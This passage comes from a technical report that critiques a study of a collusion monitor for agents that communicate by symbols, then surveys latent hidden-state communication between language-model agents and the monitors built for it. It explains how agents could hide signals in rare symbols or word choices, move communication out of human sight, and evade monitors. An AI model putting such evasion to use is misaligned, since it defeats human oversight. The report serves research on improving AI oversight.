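| Strictest setting | 5.512 | 0.179 |

Mean observer accuracy was 0.858 with the fixed monitor and 0.938 with the full system. Over the last 1,000 rounds of all five runs, accuracy fell below 0.1 in 45 rounds with the fixed monitor and in 31 with the full system. Liu calls these rounds "deep deception events". The full system made training 15% to 22% slower.

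The reward was about the same with the fixed monitor as with no monitor (p = 0.35). Liu interprets this as a failure because the agents seem to have kept colluding. The full system also left the reward unchanged (p = 0.85), but Liu interprets this as a success because the agents stayed productive. The same result can't support both interpretations, so the case for the full system depends on observer accuracy and the symbols themselves.

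Liu names several limits. The method assumes "symbolic sufficiency", meaning that agents can coordinate through discrete categories without losing too much performance. The monitor works only for pairs of agents, covers rare symbol sequences poorly and needs carefully tuned thresholds. Liu also hasn't tested the parts of the full system separately, so it's unclear whether the changing observers, the penalties or the resets made a difference.

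### Earning the maximum without messages

The calculations from here on are this report's own, not Liu's. They use the published formulas and tables because there is no public code to check them against. Liu promises code after publication in the 2025 paper and mentions a file called aim_adapter.py in the 2026 paper, but neither paper links to a repository.

Under the 2025 payoffs, cooperating always raises the joint reward. If B cooperates, A adds 6 points by cooperating on an even digit and 5 on an odd one. If B defects, A adds 4 or 3. Neither agent has to know the digit or what the other will do to maximize the joint reward. If half the digits are even, two agents that always cooperate earn an average of (10 + 8)/2 = 9 points per round.

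The rewards in the first three conditions are all within 0.04 of this figure. Their spread is also consistent with random digits. If the digits are random, two agents that always cooperate receive a reward of 8 or 10 with equal probability in each round, which gives a standard deviation of 1. The average over 300 rounds would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.058. The standard deviation in the unmonitored runs was 0.054.

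Liu acknowledges in the 2025 paper that cooperation gives the highest total reward whatever the digit, and describes this as a deliberate choice, so the reward can't show whether the agents communicate. In the paper's formulas, B also receives the digit's label and an encoding of its image, so A's message can't give B any new information about the digit, although another passage describes B as seeing only A's message. The faster learning in the 2025 paper may therefore show only that agents with a codebook learned to cooperate sooner.

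The 2026 paper describes different payoffs. Two cooperating agents get 5 points each on even digits and 3 each on odd ones, for an average joint reward of 8. A pair could average 9 only if about three quarters of the digits were even. The simplest explanation is that the software still used the 2025 payoffs, but confirming this would require checking the code. Constant cooperation is the best joint strategy under either set of payoffs.

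The game as described also leaves no room for collusion. The experimenter rewards the agents for their joint score, which they maximise by cooperating, and there is no third player they could harm or rule they could break.

### What the score punishes

A related problem is that the collusion score can penalise agents that cooperate openly. If two agents always cooperate and the observers predict every action correctly, the score is 9/1.1, or about 8.2. Liu's three main settings use penalty thresholds of 3, 7.5 and 12, so the first two would penalise this pair. With the threshold at 3, a perfectly predictable pair can avoid penalties only by earning less than 3.3 points per round.

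This explains at least part of the fall in reward to 5.512. Liu presents the fall as evidence that excessive regulation stops agents from learning, and calls the boundary between a working system and a collapsed one "razor-thin". But the threshold also has to be above 8.2 so that the monitor leaves open cooperation alone, and that figure comes from the game's payoffs, not from how agents react to oversight.

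With the threshold at 12 and an average reward of 9, penalties begin when smoothed accuracy drops below about 65%. If the observers already predict an agent's actions correctly 90% of the time, the agent gains nothing from becoming more predictable.

Oddly, the threshold for randomising the codebook rises as the observers' accuracy falls, so the system tolerates a higher collusion score when they are less accurate. Liu multiplies a base value of 18 by (1 − 0.5 × accuracy), supposedly to stop agents from exploiting periods of low accuracy. This gives a threshold of 9 at perfect accuracy and 18 at zero. The collusion score rises faster than the threshold as accuracy falls, so a monitor with zero accuracy would still trigger a reset, but later than with a constant threshold of 9.

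### Higher observer accuracy

The rise in accuracy from 0.858 to 0.938 is the main result in favour of the full system. It comes from one run, seed 0, which is labelled representative in the results table, although the abstract of the Liu paper presents the rise as a general finding. The fixed monitor's accuracy fell below 0.5 in 166 rounds across all five runs, with 75 of those rounds in seed 0 and an average of about 23 in each of the other four runs. Seed 0 was an unusually bad run for the fixed monitor, so the average difference between the two systems is probably smaller.

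Both monitors' accuracies are also low for this game. Each time B defects while A cooperates, the pair loses 5.5 points on average. If B defected in 14% of rounds, the joint reward would be at most about 8.2. The actual reward was close to 9, so B must have cooperated in nearly every round, at least among the last 300. Always guessing "cooperate" would probably have beaten both monitors, so their errors are not evidence that the symbols had a hidden meaning.

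Averaging three observers also makes accuracy steadier, whatever the agents do. If the observers' errors are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation of a single observer by √3. The fixed monitor's standard deviation was 0.214, which would fall to 0.124. The full system's was 0.122, which Liu reports as a 43% reduction in volatility. The observers' errors are probably correlated, since they learn from the same agents, so averaging may not explain the whole reduction. A fair comparison would use one observer in both conditions or three in both.

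Averaging should also make near-zero accuracy rarer, since three observers have to fail at once. The drop from 45 rounds to 31 is small by comparison. If these rounds were independent, two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time. Bad rounds probably come in clusters, which would make the evidence even weaker.

Many of the near-zero rounds may be ones in which B defected unexpectedly. Each observer makes one prediction per round, so if predictions counted only as right or wrong, the accuracy of three observers could only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The published minimum is 0.035, so "accuracy" is probably the probability that the observers gave to B's actual move, or some smoothed figure. If it is a probability, observers that have seen B cooperate hundreds of times would all score close to zero when B defects, even without any deception. Resets could also cause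 failures, because they leave the agents and the observers without a working code for a while, as Liu notes.

### The significance tests

Liu reports a highly significant difference between the rewards under the fixed monitor and the full system (t = 4.2, p < 0.001), although the averages differ by only 0.041. The test uses the variation between runs (0.025) for the fixed monitor but the variation between rounds within a run (1.000) for the full system. If the test uses the variation between runs for both, t is about 1 and p is about 0.4.

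Two agents that always cooperate would produce exactly the reported standard deviation of 1.000, which Liu attributes to the periods when the system cut the agents' reward. If the system had cut the reward for 15 rounds in just one of the five runs, the standard deviation over all the runs would have been about 1.3, and the average reward about 8.9. Either the system didn't cut any rewards in the last 300 rounds, or the published figures were calculated from the rewards before the cuts.

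Two other tests are hard to interpret. The first is for whether the rewards with the fixed monitor and with no monitor are equivalent to within 0.2 points. Liu reports that they are not (p = 0.412), but the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value below 0.01, which would mean that they are. In the second, periods of hidden collusion were shorter under the full system (p < 0.001). Liu defines these as periods of high reward with accuracy below 0.85, but doesn't report how long they were. The average accuracy of three observers would have fewer long dips than the accuracy of a single observer, even if the agents behaved identically.

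### Pure symbols and the "transparency paradox"

Liu also analysed 214,298 symbol samples from the full system. Five common pairs of symbols led to cooperation every time:

| Pair | Occurrences | Followed by cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 9,936 | 100% |
| 15, 2 | 9,731 | 100% |
| 2, 22 | 9,707 | 100% |
| 14, 23 | 9,150 | 100% |
| 10, 11 | 1,524 | 100% |

Liu calls this "semantic degradation" and argues that the monitor forced the agents to give up complex codes for simple, honest ones. But all five pairs start with a symbol below 16, and under the 2025 rule any such pair means "cooperate". If the 2026 study kept the rule and the table lists the sender's own moves, each pair has to be 100% pure, with or without a monitor.

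The table might instead list the receiver's moves, in which case the high purity could reflect a receiver that nearly always cooperates. Liu writes that rare sequences predict actions less well, which couldn't happen if the rule fixed every move in the table. To show that the monitor changed the code, Liu would need the same table for unmonitored agents. The 2025 agents, which had no monitor, ended up using mostly one sequence.

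Purity is more informative when the correct answer varies. *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) uses the same kind of codebook in a network that sorts news articles by topic, with a training term that favors symbols that each occur with a single topic. A pure symbol there helps the network distinguish sport from other news.

The five pairs could also provide spare capacity, because a choice among them at these frequencies has an entropy of about 2.16 bits. But if the agents in each training run mostly used one pair, and that pair varied between runs, most of this entropy would come from differences between runs, and the agents in any one run would have less spare capacity. Counts of the pairs in each run would show whether this happened.

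Liu uses the term "transparency paradox" for a pattern in which agents make their common symbols predictable to satisfy the monitor but can still use rare symbols for hidden messages. Liu connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The evidence is about 150,000 samples in sequences that each make up less than 0.01% of the total.

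These numbers are inconsistent. A sequence that makes up less than 0.01% of the 214,298 samples can occur at most 21 times, so the 1,024 possible pairs could account for at most 21,504 samples. Reaching 150,000 would take more than 7,000 different sequences. The figures would fit if the limit were 0.1% or if many sequences had more than two symbols, but Liu mentions neither.

The total of 214,298 samples is also surprisingly large. Two agents that each send one sequence per round produce 15,000 sequences in five runs of 1,500 rounds, so most of the samples must come from other runs or count something else.

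If the 150,000 figure is right, rare sequences make up about 70% of the samples, and the five pure pairs only 19%. That would be a serious gap in the monitor's coverage, and hard to reconcile with a code that has shrunk to a few simple signals. But rare sequences don't have to contain hidden messages. They would also result from randomness in the agents' choices, which the training objective rewards and the system encourages further for 30 rounds after each codebook reset. Liu doesn't test whether replacing a rare sequence changes what the receiver does, or compare these sequences with the rare sequences of unmonitored agents.

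The pattern could still occur in other systems. A monitor that scores average predictability has little influence on symbols that agents rarely send, and agents under pressure could learn to use those symbols. This follows from how the score works, and the experiment neither confirms nor refutes it.

### What a better test needs

The study shows that a monitor can log symbols, train observers and compute a score while agents learn, and that doing so moderately increases training time. Badly chosen thresholds can do a lot of damage, since the strictest setting lowered the reward by 39%. The idea of changing the observers at random is plausible but untested. Even symbolic sufficiency remains open in this game, because agents that don't need to communicate lose nothing when a codebook limits their messages.

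A new experiment should start with a task that requires messages. Suppose only A sees the digit, and the pair earns 10 points if B cooperates on an even digit or defects on an odd one, and nothing otherwise. Without messages, B can only guess, so the pair averages 5 points, compared with 10 when they have a working code. The experimenter can then replace A's messages with random ones and check that the average falls back to 5.

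Collusion is possible only if the game also has someone to harm or a rule to break. On some digits, for example, the pair could earn two extra points by breaking the operator's rule against taking a third player's share. The experimenter would then know in which rounds the agents broke the rule, and could compare those rounds with the monitor's alarms.

The test also needs a hidden code that the experimenter knows. Suppose the pairs (4, 5) and (15, 2) both tell B to cooperate now, but A sends the second only when B should take the third player's share ten rounds later. Both pairs would be 100% pure, and an observer could predict B's immediate move perfectly. The experimenter would run the monitor on these agents and on others that choose between the two pairs at random, then count detections and false alarms. Having A send the hidden signal in one message out of 10, then 100, then 1,000 would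 show how rare it must be for the monitor to miss it.

All three of Liu's conditions used a codebook, so they can't show what the codebook contributes. A control group should play the same game with continuous vectors, while observers of the same size try to predict B's action from those vectors. If these observers do just as well, the codebook is not what makes the agents predictable. Both kinds of agents should also train with and without penalties.

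After training, the experimenter should fit new observers to each group's log, using the same amount of data and the same number of observers per group, and compare their balanced accuracy with that of an observer that doesn't see the messages. Each group also needs many more than five runs, and the experimenter should report all of them. In Liu's study, a single run contained 45% of the rounds in which the fixed monitor's accuracy fell below one half.

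## Language-model agents that exchange hidden states

The agents in Liu's experiment had to invent a code because they started without a language. Agents built on large language models already share a language, and most exchange ordinary text that a person can read. Since 2025, however, a growing number of systems have let these agents pass each other vectors instead, so an observer again sees tables of decimals.

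### What the agents pass to each other

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token, called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token and adds it to the text. It also stores numbers from every layer, called the attention cache, so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again.

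An agent that sends text has to generate it one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process those tokens. Latent communication skips these steps by giving the receiver some of the sender's internal vectors. Yingzhuo Liu's survey, *Beyond Tokens*, compares 18 such methods.

The simplest systems pass embeddings. In CIPHER, a sender that gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40% sends the average of the two embeddings, weighted 60 to 40, instead of choosing one. Other systems pass hidden states. Interlat, the system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), rescales the sender's last-layer hidden states with a small trained network and puts them into the receiver's input. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the conversion directly, without training, while *J-Comm* (2026) connects models with different vector lengths and vocabularies.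 The largest messages are attention caches. In LatentMAS, the receiver puts the sender's cache in front of its own and continues from there.

One claimed advantage of exchanging hidden states is speed. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons in which LatentMAS ran three to seven times faster than agents exchanging text and used 50% to 80% fewer tokens. The other claimed advantage is that vectors carry more information than text.

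### Storage size and usable information

Yingzhuo Liu estimates that a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state more than 40,000. The second figure refers to storage, and even as a storage figure it is too low, because a hidden state of 4,096 32-bit numbers takes up 131,072 bits. A hidden state can carry much less information than its storage size. For example, if the sender's network involves no randomness, its hidden state can't contain more information than the text it has read. A 500-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most about 8,300 bits, and usually far fewer, since most sequences of tokens aren't sensible text.

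The receiver must also be able to tell the vectors apart. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the capacity of m vectors as m · d_eff · log₂ B, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that can vary independently and B is the number of distinguishable values for each. With 50 such coordinates and four distinguishable values for each, a vector has a capacity of 100 bits, regardless of its size in memory.

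A vector can hold more than one token. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers trained input vectors to store text, and a language model could recover up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. But a hidden state that an agent produces during a task has not been optimised for storage, and the receiver may not be able to use what it contains.

### Text is already a codebook

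Like the symbols described earlier, a token is the index of an entry in a finite list of vectors. The sender chooses it by probability instead of distance, but the receiver still gets one of the listed vectors. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe human language similarly, with each word as an index into a codebook that a community learns and maintains.

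A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is a large codebook. A 100-token message drawn from it can carry at most 100 × log₂ 100,000, or about 1,660 bits. An agent with a four-entry codebook would have to send about 830 symbols to carry as much.

| Message | Maximum bits | Can a monitor count whole messages? | Do the symbols have a public meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol from a codebook of 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
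| Two symbols from a codebook of 32 | 10 | Yes, with a long log | No |
| 100 tokens of text | 1,660 | No, nearly all are unique | Yes |
| One hidden state of 4,096 numbers | 131,072 (storage) | No, nearly all are unique | No |

A monitor that counts single tokens instead of whole messages would also need a very long log. By the formula for sampling noise, it would need about 2.5 million tokens per window to bring the Jensen-Shannon divergence expected from chance alone down to 0.01 nats, compared with 775 symbols for a codebook of 32. The token figure is rough because many tokens are rare.

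People can monitor text because they know what the words mean, and those meanings stay fairly stable. People don't agree on them perfectly, though. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that a common noun such as "penguin" has between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people. Text can also hide information behind its ordinary meaning. If a 100-token message has ten places where either of two wordings would do, the choice of wordings can carry ten hidden bits, as many as two symbols from a codebook of 32.

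A finite alphabet doesn't help a listener much if the listener doesn't know what the symbols mean. Xie and Alanwar describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began in English, confirmed that both were AI, and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. A discrete channel is easy to monitor if it has either a small number of possible messages, which the monitor can count and test, or a stable code that the monitor can read.

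### Does the receiver use the message?

In LatentMAS, a planner, a critic and a refiner pass their caches along a chain to a fourth agent, which answers the question. Such a system can outperform a single agent simply because it has better prompts. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a control in which the last agent gets the other agents' prompts but none of their hidden-state computation. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and programming, for two sizes of the open model Qwen3.

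| System | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Chain of prompts, no messages | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Chain with hidden states | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| Chain with text | 80.6% | 83.0% |

Adding the hidden states made both models worse, and text did best. The largest losses were in programming, where the larger model's score on one benchmark fell from 82% to 30% and many of its answers weren't valid code. Much of the larger model's loss came from the matrix that LatentMAS multiplies hidden states by before feeding them back in as if they were embeddings. The matrix fits the smaller model almost exactly but the larger one badly. Removing it restored most of the larger model's accuracy, but the smaller model stayed below the control either way. These results cover one system, so a better-designed channel may do better.

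Average accuracy also can't show whether the receiver used what a particular message contained. Zhang and Emu tested this on LatentMAS by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. They used grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500), and split the total effect of having a message into two parts, in percentage points:

| Problems | Model | Total effect | Effect of a message from another problem | Added by the right content |
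|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the total is close to zero because two larger effects nearly cancel. In the last row, most of the gain remained when the message came from a different problem. Each row covers only 40 to 100 problems, and the interval for the last content effect includes zero.

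Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger version with 500 examples per condition and several random seeds. They first built a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender is given four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver must identify the name paired with a given word. With the correct cache, Qwen3-8B was right every time. With a cache from a sender that had seen irrelevant pairs, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, which is about chance. When the cache came from another example, about 64% of the answers matched that example's correct option, which shows that the receiver was using the cache.

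On standard benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question, the effect disappeared. For three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and a science benchmark, and for the 8B model on medical questions, swapping caches between examples changed accuracy by less than the 2.8-point gain over text reported for LatentMAS. On the medical questions, setting the cache to zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using the wrong example's cache lowered it by only 0.4, so accuracy depended on the cache looking normal but hardly on which example it came from. Cheng and colleagues also tested two other released systems on tasks where the receiver needs private information. One system transferred part of that information, and they detected no transfer in the other.

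In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) applied the swap to a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which starts with a masked text and revises it over many passes. The agents exchange four vectors of 128 numbers while they revise. The table gives the receiver's accuracy.

| Task | Model | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
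|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts split between agents | Tiny-A2D | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Looking up a code in a partner's table | Dream-7B | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Science questions (QASC) with split evidence | Dream-7B | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

On the science questions, agents that received the wrong message did much worse than agents that received none. A single exchange just before the answer raised accuracy to 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for four earlier exchanges. But the experimenters trained a separate communication module for each task, with supervision, and didn't compare it with text messages. Reusing a module on other tasks brought no detectable benefit.

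Swapping messages tests their influence without a codebook, but averaging the results can obscure rare effects. If a hidden message changed the answer to one question in 1,000, average accuracy would change by at most 0.1 percentage points. The test also doesn't reveal what the message contained.

### Logging hidden states together with actions

To look for harm, a monitor needs the actions as well. The method of Kaur and colleagues, Verifiable Latent Alignments, gives each private message an identifier that links it to the receiver's next public action. They tested it in simulated auctions where some bidders secretly cooperate to keep prices low. The monitor computes three scores:

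1. How unusual the vectors are compared with innocent messages in the same context.
2. How far the message shifts the receiver towards low bids, compared with a matched auction in which the message is blocked or harmless.
3. Whether the vectors contain features that are rare or absent in innocent messages, according to a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector with a few active features.

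The main version checks the scores in this order and gives the highest ratings to messages that exceed all three thresholds. Its developers set the thresholds using only innocent messages. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of collusion gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen innocent case, so guessing gives 0.5. The bidders used Qwen3-0.6B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Phi-4-mini. The average AUROC was 0.993 when both bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. The first score alone reached only 0.758 and 0.628, so unusual vectors are weak evidence of collusion.

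The experimenters, not the agents, devised this collusion. They optimised a fixed vector to make the lowest bid more likely, put it in place of the sender's message, and told the receiver to infer the strategic intent of a private signal. A fixed vector is also easy to detect, because a codebook would turn it into the same symbol every time and that symbol's count would rise. The two averages include cases where the agents colluded in public text, so they don't separately measure how well the monitor detects hidden messages. The second score also requires a matched auction for comparison, which the operator of a live market doesn't have unless they can rerun the decision.

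In another test with up to 100 bidders, the second score separated collusion from innocent cases perfectly, while the first was at or slightly above chance. Some of the innocent cases were auctions with the message blocked. If the published matching rule applies to them too, the monitor compares each one with itself, so the shift is always zero and these cases are very easy to classify.

Another approach is to translate the vectors into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt vectors recover 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but they sometimes include false details, and the training objective doesn't require them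 to be readable. The method explains a single model's hidden states, not messages between agents.

Yingzhuo Liu suggests that systems that need auditing use a hybrid channel that attaches a short readable statement to each vector. Cryptography can guarantee that neither part was altered in transit, but not that the statement describes the vector accurately.

### Codebooks inside a language model

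Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to every layer of single language models, replacing each internal vector with the sum of a few codebook entries. In a model with 410 million parameters, using eight entries at a time lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 entries, accuracy was 48.4%. Many entries corresponded to recognisable topics, and switching them on made the model write about those topics.

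*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook to shorten the intermediate steps that language models often write out when solving problems. The method renders the written steps as an image, compresses the image into a few vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries. These entries are added to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, and the model learns to reason with them instead of words.

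On four sets of arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.9% with about five codebook tokens per problem, compared with 79.2% for about 105 tokens of written reasoning. Accuracy was less than one point lower than with written reasoning on the easiest set and 33 points lower on the hardest. The best continuous-vector method in that comparison averaged 47.3%. We can't attribute the loss relative to text to discretising alone, because five symbols from a codebook of 10,000 carry at most 66 bits, while 105 text tokens can carry more than 1,700. Accuracy rose with codebook size up to 10,000 entries and then levelled off, so a larger codebook didn't close the gap.

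A separate decoder translates the symbols back into text. In published examples, it got the arithmetic right but changed "Eliza" to "Ethan" and metres to miles. Chang and colleagues consider these errors inconsequential, which is reasonable for arithmetic, but an auditor investigating collusion would need the correct names.

### What a codebook between agents would have to overcome

No one appears to have published a test of a codebook between language-model agents for oversight. The codebook in Liu's *AI Mother Tongue* connects reinforcement-learning agents, and the two just described work inside a single model.

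The size of hidden-state vectors is one obstacle to replacing them with a finite set of symbols. If the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state were independent and equally variable, a codebook of 10,000 entries would leave more than 99.5% of the squared error, and halving that error would take 2,048 bits per vector. Real hidden states are more structured, but nobody knows how many entries two agents would need for a given task.

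Using several symbols per vector reduces the error but can restore the capacity that the codebook was supposed to remove. Suppose a model has 36 layers, and for each token the operator replaces each layer's cached key with one symbol and its cached value with another, both from codebooks of 16 entries. Each token then takes 72 symbols, or 288 bits. A cache for 100 tokens could carry 28,800 bits, about 17 times as much as the text.

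Large codebooks are also prone to collapse, in which many entries go unused. Chang and colleagues chose the starting entries by clustering and added random noise before each nearest-neighbour search to keep more of them in use. If agents communicated through such a codebook, the operator would also have to check that the symbols still in use keep their meanings when either model changes.

The models would probably need retraining as well. Tamkin and colleagues got much worse results when they trained only the codebooks and left the language model unchanged. When Chang and colleagues skipped the stage that teaches the model to produce the new symbols, accuracy on one set of problems fell from 63.3% to 21.4%. Retraining would be a drawback for the many latent channels that are attractive because they work without training.

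An operator willing to lose some accuracy for the sake of oversight could also go back to text, which was both the most accurate option and the only readable one in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. A codebook therefore makes most sense where generating text is too slow and the agents have only a few things to tell each other.

The code-lookup task of Gazzaev and colleagues would be a good first test of replacing hidden states with symbols. One agent knows which of ten slots to look up, and the other has the table. The first message takes up 8,192 bits, but identifying one of ten slots needs only 3.3 bits. An experimenter could replace the message with one symbol from a codebook of 16 and check whether accuracy stays at 100%. The monitor could then give the second agent each of the 16 symbols and record which slot it looks up.
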